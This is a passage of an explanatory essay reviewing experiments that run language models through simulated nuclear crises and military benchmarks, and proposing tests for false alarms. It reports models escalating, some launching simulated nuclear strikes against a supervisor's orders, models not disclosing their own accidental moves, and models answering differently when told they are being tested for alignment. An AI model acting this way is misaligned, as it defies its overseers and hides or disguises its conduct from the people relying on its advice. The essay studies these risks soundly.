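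The largest difference is how often the machine was wrong. The AI in the aircraft experiments gave wrong advice about half the time, so careful participants had reason to be suspicious. A military would soon stop using a system that was wrong that often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability changed during the task, but only 33% when it was constant. The aircraft experiments may therefore understate how often people would miss a rare mistake by a good system.

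One practical reason researchers use unreliable machines is that reliable ones would make far too few errors to study. If an AI were wrong once in 1,000 decisions, an experiment in which 500 people made ten decisions each would produce about five errors.

Armed forces make enough routine decisions to fill this gap. They could insert a few false reports into ordinary exercises, without telling the crews which reports were false, and record how many the crews caught. They could also include true warnings that looked doubtful, so that a crew could not score well by rejecting everything. The exercises would have to run on separate equipment to avoid repeating NORAD's false alarm of November 1979.

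## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run a language model through the same simulated crisis thousands of times, whereas an exercise with a real crew takes weeks to arrange. Several groups have run such simulations since 2024. Their results show how models choose among military options but reveal much less about how models misread signals, because in nearly all of these experiments the researchers tell the model what has happened and then ask it what to do.

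### The first wargames with models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. One model at a time played all the countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). All five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama 2) escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none had calmed the situation by the end. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model whose developer had not used human ratings to steer it towards preferred behaviour.

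The same year, Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and others compared models of that generation with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

Those models are long out of date, but their immediate successors behaved similarly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 newer models. Some of them launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

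### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports a tournament between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

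Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games. The mildest signal was only an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, but headlines described the result as models choosing nuclear escalation, which readers could easily take to mean nuclear attacks. The table shows how often each model reached or exceeded a given level, as a share of its 14 appearances (a game against itself counts twice).

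| Model | Nuclear signal | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, counting a game if either side reached that level. Counted by player, the rate is 32 out of 42, or 76%. Even this may be too high, because the category includes every step above the first tactical strike, and two of those steps are threats to attack cities. A model could therefore be counted without firing a weapon. Only three of the 42 players reached strategic war.

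These rates would still be alarming in a real government, but the rules of the game encouraged them. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. This pattern may reflect a general tendency in the models, or only a response to the game's incentives.

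GPT-5.2 also reached the tactical level more often in games with deadlines, doing so in all eight of its appearances, compared with one of six in games without them. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, some involving the survival of the state, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. But testing GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have made it seem very restrained.

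### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a model made a move at the nuclear level, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that model was told that the change was an accident. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

This rule was the cause both times GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below, and in the other it had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes, three steps below. It never chose to destroy cities. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic war. Some of the paper's footnotes state that GPT-5.2 chose it, which contradicts the main text.

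In that second game, GPT-5.2 chose the same tactical strikes it had announced, but an accident made the resulting action much more severe. The paper nevertheless treats the mismatch as deliberate, listing the turn as an example of the model exploiting its reputation for restraint.

The models also interpreted each other's accidental moves as deliberate. Payne's prompts invited them to consider telling the opponent that a move was unintended, but none did so explicitly. After one accidental move by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote of Claude's "consistent escalation bias". In another game, GPT-5.2 noted that its own accident might be useful because the other side could now think it was unpredictable.

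The models treated their rivals' accidental moves as deliberate, which Payne compares to the human habit of blaming other people's character for what their circumstances made them do. The comparison fits what the models wrote, but it is weak evidence that they are bad at spotting accidents, because an accidental move looked exactly like a chosen one. When an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, Pakistani officers at least had clues that it was an accident, since it carried no live warhead and no other missiles followed. The models' silence about their own accidents is more worrying. A model advising a government after a stray launch might recommend saying nothing, and India's slowness to admit its mistake was one of the main dangers in 2022.

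One scenario came close to testing a false warning. According to its prompt, intelligence agencies had high confidence that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike. Both sides apparently received the same text, so it described preparations that neither had made. Claude pointed out that its country's intelligence on the opponent was only "moderate with significant gaps" and wrote that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was meant to prevent. It began by sending its forces back to their starting positions. In a different game, Gemini took the warning literally and launched a strategic nuclear attack on the fourth turn. However, the prompt also described destruction as certain for a side that failed to strike first, so a model that attacked may have been following the premise of the game. Only a few games used this scenario.

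### The same question asked five times

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, from the research institute CSIS and the company Scale AI, avoids some of these problems because it has no opponent and no score. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times by choosing from a fixed list of options, giving about 380,000 responses.

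The table covers the escalation scenarios. A nuclear option means either threatening to use nuclear weapons or using them.

| Model | Chose a nuclear option | Chose nuclear use | All five runs agreed | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
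| GPT-5.2 | 15% | under 0.1% | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 16% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |

Nuclear use was under 2% for every model, far below what Payne's tournament might suggest. Threats made up nearly all of the nuclear answers.

For anyone who might use such a model, the most important result is probably that its answers varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A staff officer who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Some of this variation arose because the researchers used a fairly high level of randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time. They had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether the models are less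 consistent than experts.

A single test can easily miss advice that a model rarely gives. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in ten when asked a particular question, even five runs have a 59% chance (0.9^5) of missing it. Consistent advice isn't necessarily good. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

The country mattered more than the added sentences. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and Pakistan does threaten early use. In a sample of answers they read, a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The benchmark tests what models advise a country to do, not how they interpret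 another country's actions. If models also expect North Korea to use nuclear weapons more readily, they might be quicker to interpret an ambiguous North Korean launch as an attack.

The added sentences show how a mistaken assessment could affect a model's advice. In one version, they said that analysts called the situation a threat to national survival and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear options by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM, but the share did not change significantly for the other five models. The advice would presumably have shifted by the same amount if another AI system had invented the analysts' judgement.

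### Advice about other countries' nuclear programmes

In another 25 scenarios, the models advised a government on how strongly to act against another country's nuclear programme. Every model chose the middle option most often, from 51% of the time for Claude to 67% for GPT. In one scenario, this option is a covert operation to sabotage production. Claude chose the strongest option least often (1% of the time) and DeepSeek most often (9%). On average, the models chose it 22% of the time when advising Israel, 9% when advising the United States and 3% when advising Germany. Israel has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, so the models may simply have learned this pattern from its history.

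The paper's worked example swaps two of these labels. The text for "no intervention" describes a military operation, and the text for "high intervention" recommends doing nothing. This may be only a misprint, but if the scoring contained the same mistake, that one scenario could change a model's rate by as much as 4 percentage points, which is large compared with rates of 1 to 9%.

The example also states as fact that an unstable regime has acquired materials for a nuclear weapon. In 2002, a central question about Iraq was whether such claims were true. A model could give sensible advice in all 25 scenarios and still misjudge the evidence for such a claim, for example by mistaking rocket tubes for centrifuge parts.

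### Changing the settings and the wording

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They repeated part of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear escalation. The game began from a neutral situation, with no attack under way. At the normal setting, the average score was 6.37.

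A model's temperature controls how random its wording is. Cutting it from 1 to 0.5 reduced the average score by 38%, and cutting it almost to zero reduced the score by 48%. At the normal temperature, adding a short summary of research on escalation to the instructions lowered the score by only 8%. Asking the model to write privately about balancing its aims against the risks lowered it by 28%, and asking it to write about ways to de-escalate lowered it by 57%. That last instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, though there had been only about six across ten runs of the original game.

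These simple changes had large effects. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but that conclusion is too strong for results from one small model in one scenario. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims. An instruction to look for ways to de-escalate may soften a model's advice after a real attack as well as after a false alarm. A lower temperature makes answers more repeatable, so a model that misreads a report may give the same wrong answer every time.

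A prompt's wording can also make a test misleading. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. The average was 21, but it fell to 7 when the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values", and all 20 models became less willing. Most of the experiments above are fairly obviously artificial, so a model in a real headquarters might behave differently. It could be more aggressive because nothing suggests a test, or more careful because nothing suggests a game.

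Without the extra sentence, the probability of success influenced 17 of the 20 models more than anything else, including civilian deaths. The prompt gave this probability as "low" or "high" and attributed it to analysts. A false forecast of an easy victory could therefore push these models towards war more than any other single error, but the prompt included no reason to doubt the forecast.

The language of the prompt can also affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a country that could win immediately by launching a nuclear weapon, with no possibility of retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended the strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Allies using the same model in different languages could therefore get different advice about the same event.

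### Choosing an action and recognising an event

For a harmless event to produce a wrong recommendation to use force, a model would usually have to make two mistakes:

chance of wrongly recommending force = chance of taking the event for an attack × chance of then recommending force

Suppose one model mistakes 1% of harmless events for attacks and recommends force in half of those cases. It would wrongly recommend force in 0.5% of harmless events. A second model mistakes 10% of harmless events for attacks but recommends force in only 20% of those cases, so its rate is 2%. Most published experiments measure only how often a model recommends force after identifying an attack. By that measure the second model would look safer, though it would wrongly recommend force four times as often. A model's mistake can also matter when the model doesn't recommend force. In 2026, a chatbot misidentified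 a Chinese ship's cargo, and people planned the boarding themselves.

The models in these experiments can also rarely check information before choosing an action. Jensen and colleagues note that their format leaves out actions such as requesting more information. When they added "None of the above" to a small sample, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. Across all topics, models that chose it mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers prevented worse mistakes by asking other command posts what their sensors showed.

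A few recent tests come closer to measuring misreading. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 military situations based on real conflicts since 1945. Some versions left out 20 to 80% of the information, and others included conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. Performance fell sharply as more information was removed. But the main score rates the quality of the plan, including its targets and timing, so a model that ignored a false report by luck could still do well. Li and colleagues also used an AI model to resolve conflicting historical accounts for the scenarios, though human experts reviewed the results.

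*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested how well models could forecast a real war, the 2026 Middle East conflict, using only what was publicly known at successive moments. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on ambiguous politics involving several governments. This fits the distinction between puzzles and mysteries, and it suggests that models are weakest at judging intentions, which matter most at a flashpoint. But the war was still going on, and many of the questions did not yet have final answers.

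Tests with known answers are easier to score. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tests whether models can establish what happened in a cyberattack by having them read reports and extract facts such as the name of the group responsible. It warns that models can be overconfident and blame the wrong group. It used older models, and reading a finished report is easier than working out who is behind an intrusion.

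The clearest example comes from weather forecasting. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) compared models' answers with real American weather alerts and counted both missed threats and false alarms. Without access to the alerts, an assistant described conditions as calm or free of threat in 38% of the cases where an official warning was in force. With access, it made no such mistakes in two sets of 66 and 69 responses, though with only 66 responses the true rate could still be about 4%. One version with access also raised alarms on quiet days, but a clear instruction about what to do when there were no alerts helped with this.

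The study also found problems that military testers would need to avoid. An automatic text search caught only 4 of the 57 false reassurances that people found by reading the answers. Software that did not check an alert's status could present a test warning as a real one, which is roughly what happened at NORAD in November 1979.

Nobody appears to have published a similar military test. Such a test would give models files of radar tracks, messages and intelligence reports, with most files covering harmless events and some covering real attacks. Testers would plant false reports in some files, allow requests for more evidence and "cannot tell" as responses, and count false alarms and missed threats separately. They would also need invented cases, because models' training data includes accounts of the famous ones.

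An experiment to measure a language model's false alarms, like an experiment on people, would have to be large to catch a reliable system's rare mistakes. With only 200 harmless files, a model with a 0.5% false-alarm rate and one with a 0.05% rate would probably each raise one false alarm or none. Jensen and colleagues collected 380,000 answers from models, but these came from only 151 scenarios. Writing thousands of realistic, distinct files would take far more work than running the models on them.
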